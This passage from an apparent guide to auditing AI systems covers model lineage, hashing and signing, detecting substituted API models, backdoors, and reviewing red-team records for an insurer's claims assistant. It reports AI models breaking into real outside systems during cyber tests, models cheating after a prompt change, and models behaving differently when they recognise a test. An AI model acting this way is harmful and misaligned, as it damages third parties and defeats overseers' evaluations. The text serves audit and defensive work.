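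Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose origins the developers had documented, comparing each with eight possible parents. It found all 13 true matches and produced no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. This is a good result, but the test was small. The tool can recognize only 37 base models, so "no match" doesn't mean that a publisher trained its model from scratch. A publisher may also be able to disguise the weights to hide a model's origin. The tool can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

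The insurer's auditor can run such a test on the classifier, because the insurer has the file, but can't access the weights of the vendor's model. Friedman and Leiserson observe that many of the largest vendors treat lineage and training data as trade secrets, and recommend recording the gap as a "known unknown" instead of dropping the field. They also suggest that customers ask vendors specific questions. For example, the vendor might refuse to list its datasets but agree to certify that none of them contains leaked insurance records.

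### Checking licences and known vulnerabilities

Suppose the test shows that the classifier's publisher fine-tuned an open-weight model. The classifier's page lists a permissive licence, but the base model's licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on that restriction. The publisher may have had no right to drop it. The insurer's lawyers have to decide whether the restriction affects the assistant, and they can't if the bill of materials lists only the permissive licence.

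An auditor should read the licence itself and not rely on the entry in the bill of materials. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every SBOM tool tested was less than 20 percent accurate on licences and suppliers, often because the projects' own records were incomplete or inconsistent. *ES-Trace* cites a study of more than 1,800 text datasets, which found that hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70 percent of cases. A blank licence field therefore doesn't mean that no conditions apply.

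The insurer can check for known vulnerabilities with a scanner that compares the list with public security advisories. The result depends heavily on the scanner, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence. *Software Dark Matter* describes an earlier comparison in which nine tools examined the same application and reported anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable components.

The auditor can test the insurer's process by choosing a few components with published flaws, confirming that the scanner raised an alert for each, and finding out what the staff did about it. Sometimes the right response is to do nothing, for example when the flaw is in a part of the component that the assistant never uses. Producers can publish a machine-readable notice, in a format such as VEX, stating that a flaw doesn't affect their product. The auditor should check that the notice covers the version in use and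 comes from someone in a position to know.

### Whether the list changes when the system does

CISA expects a new SBOM for every new version or update of a program. To test this, the auditor goes back to the list of changes from the production system and picks some that added, replaced or removed a component. Each should have a new bill of materials with a matching date and version. The translation package is already evidence of a problem, because the insurer released two versions without removing it from the bill of materials.

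Reperformance gives stronger evidence. The auditor asks an engineer to add a harmless package and a call to an outside service to a test copy of the assistant, and then to generate the list again. If the package appears but the service doesn't, the process will also miss the next letter-reading service, however often the insurer runs it. The insurer could fix this by comparing the list with the network log every month.

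CISA acknowledges that software a supplier runs in the cloud changes so often that a new list for every update could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It mentions an API that provides snapshots as one way to keep up. The insurer could ask the vendor for a snapshot whenever the model version changes and at the end of each quarter.

Some important changes don't alter the list of components. The engineers might move the classifier's threshold or add one sentence to the instructions, and in Vaid's experiments a single sentence in the prompt made many agents cheat. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM shows what goes into a system but can't fully capture how the system behaves at a particular moment. The G7 elements have no separate entry for instructions. The insurer can partly address this by treating the instructions and the settings file as components, each with its own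 version and hash, so that a change to either produces a new list.

### Security controls and rented models

An entry in the security cluster can be accurate even if the control it describes doesn't work. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks authors to describe the controls they have implemented, such as input filters and tools against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The insurer can truthfully list its classifier however many attacks it misses. The entry still helps the auditor plan, because it lists controls to test and shows what the insurer believes is protecting its customers. If the list includes a security metric, such as the share of attacks blocked, the auditor should trace it to a test run, as with any number in a model card.

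Both CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group instruct authors to record a hash as unknown if they don't have the file. The insurer rents the vendor's model and has never had its weights, so "unknown" is the correct entry for the model's hash.

But the correct entry does not protect against a substitution. If the vendor replaced the weights in February and kept the same model name, the insurer's list would not change, and every field would still be accurate. The vendor could supply a hash on request, but the insurer would have no file to check it against. For the classifier, the insurer has both the hash and the file, so the auditor can hash the file again and check whether the two hashes match.

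## Checking that the model in use is the approved one and was not tampered with

If the classifier's hash matches the one in the bill of materials, the insurer still has the file it listed, but the match doesn't show who made the file or whether the model is any good. Model integrity means that the model in use is the approved one and that nobody tampered with it in training, storage or delivery. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the file is unchanged, whether it came from the claimed publisher, and whether the model was sound when the publisher made it. Cryptography can settle the first two questions almost completely, but it can't show whether the model was sound.

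### Hashing the right files

Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under a common hash function such as SHA-256, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical.

The auditor takes the approved hash from the approval record, finds the file that the classifier's server loads, computes its hash independently and compares the two. The easiest mistake is to hash the wrong copy. For example, engineers may keep the approved file in an archive while the server runs a different one. Another mistake is to accept the hash on the server's status page, since an administrator who replaced the model could have changed that too. The insurer should store the approved hash where the people who can replace the file can't edit it.

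A model is usually a folder of files that includes the weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If someone changed the tokenizer, the classifier could misclassify requests even though the hash of its weights still matched that of the approved model.

### Checking who signed the model

A digital signature ties the files to a publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key that nobody else should have. The auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, verifies the list's signature with the matching public key, and confirms that the key belongs to the expected publisher.

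Verifiers can easily skip checking who owns the key. The format accepts many kinds of keys, including ones that nobody else vouches for, so an attacker could publish an altered classifier under a name one letter away from the real publisher's and sign it with a valid key. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the format, lets publishers sign with an existing online account instead of a key they have to look after, and records signatures in a public log. The person verifying a model has to specify which account should have signed it. The auditor should get that account name from the publisher's website or contract, not from the download page, which an attacker could have written.

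Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has used the format for all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has also adopted it. If the classifier's publisher doesn't sign, the insurer can still record the file's hash on the day it approves it. The insurer can then detect later changes to the file, but not tampering that happened before that day.

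Build provenance is a record of how the publisher produced the model, including the data, code and machines. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue for enforcing verifiable claims about training and release. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* lists several research tools that produce such records. One of them, AIBoMGen, signs a bill of materials during training, with hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment. An auditor could use this record to confirm that the publisher trained the classifier on the datasets it claims. The contents of those datasets would still need a separate check.

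### Verifying the model when it loads

A signature protects the insurer only if something checks it before the classifier starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that publishers sign models, but that checking the signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. In many systems the server fetches the model from a storage address each time it starts, and whoever controls that address can change what the server receives.

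Checking the hash needn't slow the server down. For a 140-gigabyte model, Kliukovkin found that computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time, while doing it afterwards added 53 percent. Kliukovkin has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used program for running models, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026. It describes several ways in which a check can fail, which the insurer's auditor can turn into tests on a spare server:

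| What the auditor does | What should happen | What it means if the classifier starts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | The classifier refuses to start | Nothing compares the file with the approved hash |
| Deletes the signature | The classifier refuses to start | An attacker can avoid the check by removing the signature |
| Makes the checking program crash | The classifier refuses to start | The check protects only while everything works |
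| Installs an older version with a valid signature | The classifier refuses to start | An attacker can bring back a version with known weaknesses |
| Installs another signed model from the same publisher | The classifier refuses to start | The check covers the publisher but not the model |

Some systems only log a warning and start the model anyway. This gives no protection, but Kliukovkin would allow it for a limited time while a company introduces the checks.

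Even a good check covers only the moment when it runs. Someone with access to the server could replace the file afterwards, and some systems restart a model from a stored copy without checking it again. The auditor should find out who has had write access to the model's folder since the last check, which is an ordinary test of access controls.

### Why compression needs a new approval

Suppose the insurer's engineers compress the classifier in June, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster. The hash changes, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change to a model requires new hashes and a new signature.

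The engineers could sign the compressed file, but a signature would show only that they made it. To confirm that they made it faithfully, someone else has to compress the original again and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded all the information an outsider would need to repeat the compression.

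Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections. They reproduced only one from the published information alone, but seven once they also knew how strongly the publisher had compressed each part of the model and which compiler setting to use. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. The setting affects how the computer rounds intermediate results, so two honest engineers can produce different files from the same model. In one comparison, two such files differed by only 0.06 percent on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A changed hash is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

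Compression can noticeably affect a model's performance. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several models with compressed copies. A small Llama model's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent, while a larger Llama model's score barely changed. These results are little evidence of how compression would affect a classifier that detects attempts to steal data, so the insurer has to test its own.

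The insurer could run both versions on 10,000 stored requests, 200 of which are known attacks. Suppose they agree on 9,970, or 99.7 percent. If 12 of the 30 disagreements are attacks that the original blocked and the compressed version allows, the guardrail now lets through an additional 6 percent of the known attacks, despite the high agreement rate. Small changes in scores matter most near the blocking threshold, and attackers may well write requests that score close to it.

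The auditor should treat the compressed classifier as a new model, with its own approval, hash and tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. If the March opinion includes the hash of the audited classifier, readers can see that the opinion doesn't cover the file installed in June.

### Comparing a rented model's answers with a reference

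Without a file to hash, the insurer could ask the vendor's model for its name, but the answer would be poor evidence. Cai and colleagues found that models usually identified their family and developer correctly, but rarely their size or whether someone had compressed them. A hidden instruction could also make a model give another name.

A better check is to compare the model's answers statistically with those of a reference model. In model equality testing, the auditor sends the same prompts to both models and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to learn how large a difference arises by chance. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the original one, the test indicates that the models differ.

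*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of this test on six services whose models the researchers knew. Three of the services secretly used a substitute. The paper also tested fingerprinting, which sends specially designed questions and looks for the closest match to the answers in a library of known models. Of 24 services from three unofficial resellers, 11 matched by fingerprint a model other than the one advertised. The insurer buys directly from the vendor, so that rate is weak evidence about its own risk.

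A model can also have the right identity and still perform badly. Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 percent on a medical exam through Google's own API but about 37 percent through the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the amount of reasoning to save money.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with its own earlier ones. Some prompts leave two tokens almost exactly tied as the most likely answer, so the model switches between them even at temperature 0. A slight change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer each time. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three new answers to each. If the model hasn't changed and the tied answers are equally likely, the three new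 answers to any one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time. They will agree for all five prompts only about once in a thousand tries (0.25⁵).

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the company Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different one. The test can't distinguish a new model from a change in the vendor's software or hidden instructions, but any of these would be a reason for the insurer to repeat its own tests.

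*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to detect a provider that uses a different model for only some of the answers. The test uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for legitimate differences in settings, it counts the answers that remain very surprising. The insurer can't use this test because its vendor keeps the weights private, but it could if it rented an open-weight model from a hosting company.

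| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported accuracy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers from the approved model | 4.7% false alarms; 18.7% of substitutions missed | A closely related model |
| Fingerprinting (Zhang and colleagues) | A library of known models | 3% false alarms; 5% of substitutions missed | The right model with worse settings |
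| Tied answers (Chauvin and colleagues) | A baseline recorded earlier | Ranks a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time | Any change made before the baseline |
| Surprising answers (Mei and colleagues) | The advertised model's weights | At most 6.9% false alarms; with 10% of answers replaced, caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 comparisons | Some deployments of the previous release |

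The accuracy figures come from different models and kinds of substitution, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The results for closely related models matter most to the insurer, because a vendor is more likely to substitute one of these than a competitor's model. When Mei and colleagues used the previous release of a model as the substitute, their test detected it fairly often in some setups. But in one setup with long answers, it detected the substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

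Compression is also hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Equality testing detected compression in some larger models, but not when only 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed copy.

### Using these tests on the insurer's vendor

The insurer should record a baseline in March, on the same days the auditor tests the assistant. If it waits until June, it can't show that the June model is the one the auditor tested. The tied-answer method suits a private model best, provided the API shows the start of the model's output. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't use it on two services that hid the model's reasoning. If the reasoning is hidden, the insurer can store a larger set of March answers and use equality testing instead.

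At a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent, a daily test would raise about four alarms in a 90-day quarter even if the vendor changed nothing. After an alarm, the insurer should repeat the test and ask the vendor what changed. If the difference persists, the insurer should rerun the March attacks regardless of the vendor's answer.

A pass is weaker evidence than an alarm because the test can miss a substitute model. If a substitute handles a tenth of the traffic, it would answer only one or two of fifteen daily requests. A dishonest vendor could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model, a tactic that Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. The auditor can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking customer questions through the insurer's normal account at irregular times.

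Unlike hashes, statistical tests can detect changes in a model's behaviour when its weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues recount that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025, affecting 16 percent of requests to one model at their peak. The company took weeks to notice, and a hash of the weights would have matched throughout that time.

### What attested hardware adds

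Attested hardware could give the insurer much stronger evidence about the vendor's model. A protected area of the processor hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs a statement containing the hashes. If the vendor's servers reported the same hashes in March and June, the insurer would know, without needing the weights, that they had loaded the same model both times. Ghanem and Al-Bander put such records in their top grade of evidence.

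Recent NVIDIA AI processors support this. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one and found that the protection reduced total output by about 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 percent with a single request. The main obstacle is that the vendor has to offer the service. The insurer would also have to trust the hardware maker and need confirmation that its requests went to the protected machines. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif says that no production system signs individual answers to tie them to a model version. The insurer's auditor can ask the vendor for attestation but should plan to work without it.

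### Why a matching hash can't rule out poisoned training

All these checks assume that the approved model was sound. Data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to a model's training data, can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a poisoned classifier might block every attack in the insurer's tests but allow any request that contains a certain odd phrase. The publisher might sign the model without knowing about the backdoor. The hash would match, the signature would be valid, and the classifier would start normally.

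Liu and Tsai acknowledge that their method cannot detect harm already present in the original weights. Honest compression reproduces the harmful model, and anyone who repeats the process gets the same file. They also found that a deliberate edit to a compressed model could escape their statistical checks, so they rely on recreating the file exactly.

Screening the training data doesn't solve the problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed in a stress test that data could pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An auditor who is told that the publisher filtered its data should therefore not take this as proof that the data was harmless. It doesn't necessarily help if nearly all the data is clean, either. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026), a study of small models, found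 that adding clean data could strengthen a hidden backdoor. So if a publisher says that only a tiny share of the training examples looked suspicious, the auditor still needs to know what happened to those examples.

### What evidence of soundness remains

Data provenance records show where the model's publisher got each dataset and who changed it. An auditor can use them to check whether the publisher used a source later found to be poisoned. They can't show that a trusted source contained nothing harmful, and the publisher may refuse to share them.

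Training access records show who could change the data, the training code or the weights. The auditor can look for people who had more access than they needed and for changes that nobody reviewed. These records are most useful against tampering inside the publisher's systems. They can't reveal whether data was poisoned before it arrived, and an authorised employee who added a backdoor would leave the same entries as one doing normal work.

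Behavioural tests are good at finding general weaknesses but poor at finding a secret trigger, because they cover only the inputs that the auditor tries. If the trigger were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a day would take more than 2,700 years. The auditor can do better by concentrating on likely triggers, such as rare phrases, odd formatting and other languages, but a clean result doesn't rule out a trigger that the auditor didn't try.

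Internal inspection means studying the model's weights and its internal activity as it processes an input. An expert might find that one unusual phrase sharply reduces the classifier's attack score and then confirm this with ordinary requests. A confirmed finding is strong evidence of a problem, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is free of backdoors, since no established method can show this.

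The insurer can test the classifier's behaviour and inspect its internals because it has the weights. If it suspects this publisher, it could also run a second classifier built on a different base model and trained on different data, since the two are less likely to share a backdoor. For the vendor's model, it can only test behaviour and ask for a report from an independent auditor who has examined the training data and access records.

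The insurer can claim that the classifier's files match the approved hashes, that the expected publisher signed them, and that specified tests found no hidden triggers. The auditor shouldn't agree to test the broader claim that neither model contains a backdoor, because the available evidence could contradict it but never support it. The insurer can also limit the damage from a backdoor that those tests missed by restricting in code which customer files the assistant can open.

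## Reviewing adversarial test records

When the auditor asks how the insurer has looked for weaknesses in its claims assistant, the head of claims systems produces a ten-page report. In November, the product team hired a security firm to attack version 11 of the assistant. The firm's two testers got it to leak data twice, and the report lists both problems as resolved. This is adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or break its rules to find weaknesses before others do.

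### Why a list of flaws isn't enough

IT auditors are used to penetration test reports. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a company's computers with its permission and list the flaws they find. The company fixes the flaws, the testers confirm the fixes, and the auditor checks that no flaw on the list remains unfixed.

Such a list is less useful for a chatbot. If the payment program lets users open each other's files because a check is missing, a programmer can close the hole by adding the check. If a request makes the vendor's model reveal a neighbour's claim, the engineers can add an instruction against it, but a customer can still ask for the same thing in other words. The auditor therefore reads a red-team record mainly to learn how hard people tried and what they failed to find. Two testers who find nothing in an afternoon submit the same empty list as ten who find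 nothing in two months, but only the longer exercise is good evidence that the system is hard to break.

Penetration tests also have limits of time and scope, and good reports state them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes how testers and the host organisation agree on the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the rules and the legal limits before a test starts. It argues that AI red teams have not yet shown this discipline and recommends that they adopt it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on scope or criteria, and that some exercises may be more for show than for protection. An auditor therefore can't assume that a document called a red-team report contains any particular information.

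### The fields a usable record needs

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that specifications for testing AI developers' security could set the testers' expertise, team size, duration and starting access. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a usual format for recording findings and written instructions that can cover existing safeguards and priority risks. An auditor needs most of these details and a few others. The table shows what the insurer's auditor finds.

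| Field | What the record should give | The insurer's November record |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact version, instructions and settings | Version 11; customers now use version 12 |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on or off | Classifier on; nothing about the vendor's own filters |
| Testers | Number, skills and languages | Two website security specialists, on their first chatbot |
| Time and budget | Working days and any limit on requests | Four days, no limit |
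| Access | What the testers could see and use | A customer login to a test copy; no sight of the instructions |
| Attack types | General categories, including those left out | Requests for others' data and attempts to override instructions; no uploaded letters |
| Attempts | The number, with repeats counted separately | "About 600" |
| Success criterion | A rule written before the test | Any personal detail of another customer |
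| Grader | Who judged the answers, and who checked the judgments | One of the testers; nobody checked |
| Results | Every attempt, including failures and near misses | The two leaks only |
| Fixes and retests | What changed, and how often the testers tried again | One new instruction; each leak retried once |

The auditor asks the firm for the stored conversations and compares them with the test copy's log. Suppose the log contains only 410 requests from the testers' accounts, fewer than the firm reported. The firm may have used another account, or counted requests that it drafted but never sent. Until someone explains the difference, the auditor should rely on the logged figure of 410.

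The retests are the weakest part of this record. If a leak had appeared in one run out of five, a single retry would come out clean 80 percent of the time even if the new instruction did nothing. In that case, twenty retries would all come out clean only about 1 percent of the time (0.8²⁰). The testers should also reword the request, because the engineers may have blocked only the exact wording in the report.

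Near misses belong in the record because a count of successes doesn't show how close the other attempts came. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. At the insurer, an answer that confirmed a policy number without naming its owner would be a near miss.

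### How the instructions affect what testers find

The insurer's record also lacks the instructions that the product team gave the testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. They ranged from a single line to hundreds of words, and time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

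To measure how much the instructions matter, the researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Including examples in the instructions was associated with more successes, and defining the harm with fewer.

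The researchers deliberately varied the instructions' level of detail, but they only recorded which instructions had examples or definitions. Because there were just five original instructions, the associations with examples and definitions could partly reflect other differences between the instructions. The attackers were also AI models, although people wrote the original instructions for human testers.

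The two leaks show a weakness whatever instructions the product team wrote, so Feffer and colleagues go too far, for successful attacks, in concluding that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions. Their conclusion is much closer to the truth for failed attacks. If the instructions told the testers to concentrate on offensive language, their failure to find a third leak is little evidence that none exists. Some organisations keep instructions secret to prevent misuse, but the auditor can offer to read them at the firm's office.

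### How test conditions change the meaning of a result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than AISI's April simulation and, unlike that one, no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

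A reader who saw only the success rate might conclude that any OpenAI customer can now break into a well-defended company. The test conditions don't support that:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but not what the public product allows.
- The network had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access.
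- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as if an attacker already had a foothold.

Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most, which gave them fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. The result is strong evidence of a rapid advance, since no model before Mythos Preview had finished even the weakly defended April network.

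When test conditions help the attacker, a success is generally weaker evidence about the real system and a failure is stronger evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with its safeguards off and a head start. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, which makes the failure less reassuring.

The insurer's testers logged in as ordinary customers and never saw the assistant's instructions, so the two leaks they found are strong evidence of a real weakness. Their roughly 400 failed requests are weaker evidence of safety, because some attackers will know more. For example, someone who guesses which open-weight classifier the insurer uses can download and study it. A clean result from testers who had the classifier file and the full instructions would be stronger evidence of safety.

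If the testers also attack a copy with the classifier switched off, the record must show which setup produced each result. Otherwise a reader could mistake a leak from the unprotected model for a failure of the whole assistant, or attribute the classifier's refusals to the vendor's model.

### Auditing the test environment

AISI's setup error did no damage outside the simulation, but other testers' errors have. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus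 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An auditor who asks a company for all its test transcripts should therefore find out how the company searched for them and compare the number of transcripts with an independent count of runs.

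Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not, and had acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements. Auditors who read test transcripts could easily make the same mistake.

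Even deliberately chosen settings can go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, in which AISI had intentionally allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, though AISI found no resulting harm. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI had no monitor built to watch the runs live, and its security team noticed the problem only when unusual data left the network. CyberScoop reports that, in the same month, a misconfiguration at the testing firm Irregular let OpenAI models reach and exploit a real website.

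These organisations specialise in such tests, so the insurer's auditor shouldn't assume that a small security firm got everything right. Before relying on a test or starting a new one, the auditor can check several things:

- From inside the test environment, an attempt to reach a blocked address fails.
- The network log for the test days contains only expected connections.
- The prompts describe the environment truthfully, and someone has shown that the task can be solved within the rules.
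- A named person watches the runs and can stop them.

If the insurer's test copy contains real claim files, every successful attack shows a real customer's data to the testers. If the copy is still connected to the letter-reading service, test letters go to a supplier that the insurer never assessed. The copy can also differ from the live assistant in ways that spoil the results, such as a stricter blocking threshold, so the auditor should compare their settings and file hashes.

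### When a model recognises the test

Replacing the real claim files with invented ones protects customers but may affect the result. If the files belong to "Test Customer 1" and "Test Customer 2", the model may detect the test and behave differently, as people may when auditors observe them at work.

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, the best scores were 0.83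 overall and 0.95 for conversations in which the model worked as an agent. The two studies used different conversations, so their scores don't show how much models improved.

Both studies asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not act on it. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) recounts work from 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested.
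- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar intervention on two models, which did not increase their bias towards preserving themselves. But strengthening one model's awareness of the test reduced its measured bias from 56.7 to 39.9 percent.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

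Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse if it infers that its actions have no consequences, so an auditor can't assume that a system that recognizes a test will look better than it is. The claims assistant might refuse to discuss "Test Customer 2" because the name suggests a test, or reveal everything because the customer is obviously invented.

Searching the transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" helps, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so making the test realistic is better. Testers can give invented customers ordinary names and plausible claims, write as customers do, and mix their attacks with routine questions.

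The auditor can also take real conversations from the log, remove the assistant's last answer and have the current version answer again. Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the earlier answers still affects how realistic such a conversation looks. This should be less of a problem for the insurer if the same vendor's model wrote those answers.

Auditors of human controls watch the controls being carried out and also inspect approvals from days when nobody was watching. Similarly, the insurer's auditor can check the log for attacks that real customers have tried. If the assistant refused nearly every test attack but complied more often with similar attacks in the log, the tests were probably unrealistic.

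### Signs of a weak record

Some features of a record should make the auditor suspicious, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| One short round of tests | The system had little access to sensitive data at the time | Ask what the testers would have tried next, and treat it as untested |
| No successful attacks | The system is hard to break | Read the failed attempts, and check whether the testers can find a known weakness |
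| Fixes but no retest | The company removed the feature altogether | Confirm the removal, or repeat the attack many times in different words |
| Testers chosen by the product team | The team knew which specialists it needed | Find out who set the scope, who could edit the report and whether further work depended on the result |

A test that finds no weaknesses is the hardest to interpret. The insurer can check such a result by planting a weakness in a copy of the assistant and giving the copy to the testers without telling them what the weakness is. If they miss it, their failure to find others is poor evidence that none exist. If they find it, they have shown some skill, although a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

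The auditor should also check that the testers tried simple attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. The insurer's record would have a serious gap if the testers spent four days on ingenious requests but never tried entering a neighbour's policy number.

A fixed fee can also discourage effort, because the firm earns the same whether it searches hard or stops early, and it may hope that a favorable report brings more work. *AI Security Priorities* recommends incentives that reward thorough searching over minimal compliance. The insurer could pay a bonus for each weakness that someone other than the firm confirms.

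### Whether to review, repeat or commission tests

Reviewing an existing record costs the least, and it may be enough if the testers were competent and independent, the record is complete and the system has not changed. The insurer's November record meets none of these conditions. It still shows which attacks somebody has already tried, and the two leaks are evidence that the assistant's protections can fail.

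Repeating recorded attacks is a form of reperformance. The auditor can rerun both leaks and a random sample of the failed attempts on version 12, many times each, and have a second person grade the answers. This tests whether the fixes work, whether the original grading was right and whether old problems have returned in the new version. It can't reveal a weakness that the original testers never looked for.

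AI has made it cheaper to run the attacks in a new adversarial test. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated. But people still have to write the instructions and build a safe environment, which can cost far more than the attacks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a network that GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into for $168. An insurer that commissions tests also needs permission from the vendor, whose contract may forbid attacks on its model.

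The insurer's auditor can reasonably commission new tests only for the gaps. The most urgent gap is uploaded letters, because the November testers left them out and the classifier never reads them. The auditor or the board should choose the testers, who should include someone with experience of language models. Any attack that succeeds or comes close in either exercise then goes into the agreed set for the March tests of version 12.

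## Measuring whether guardrails work

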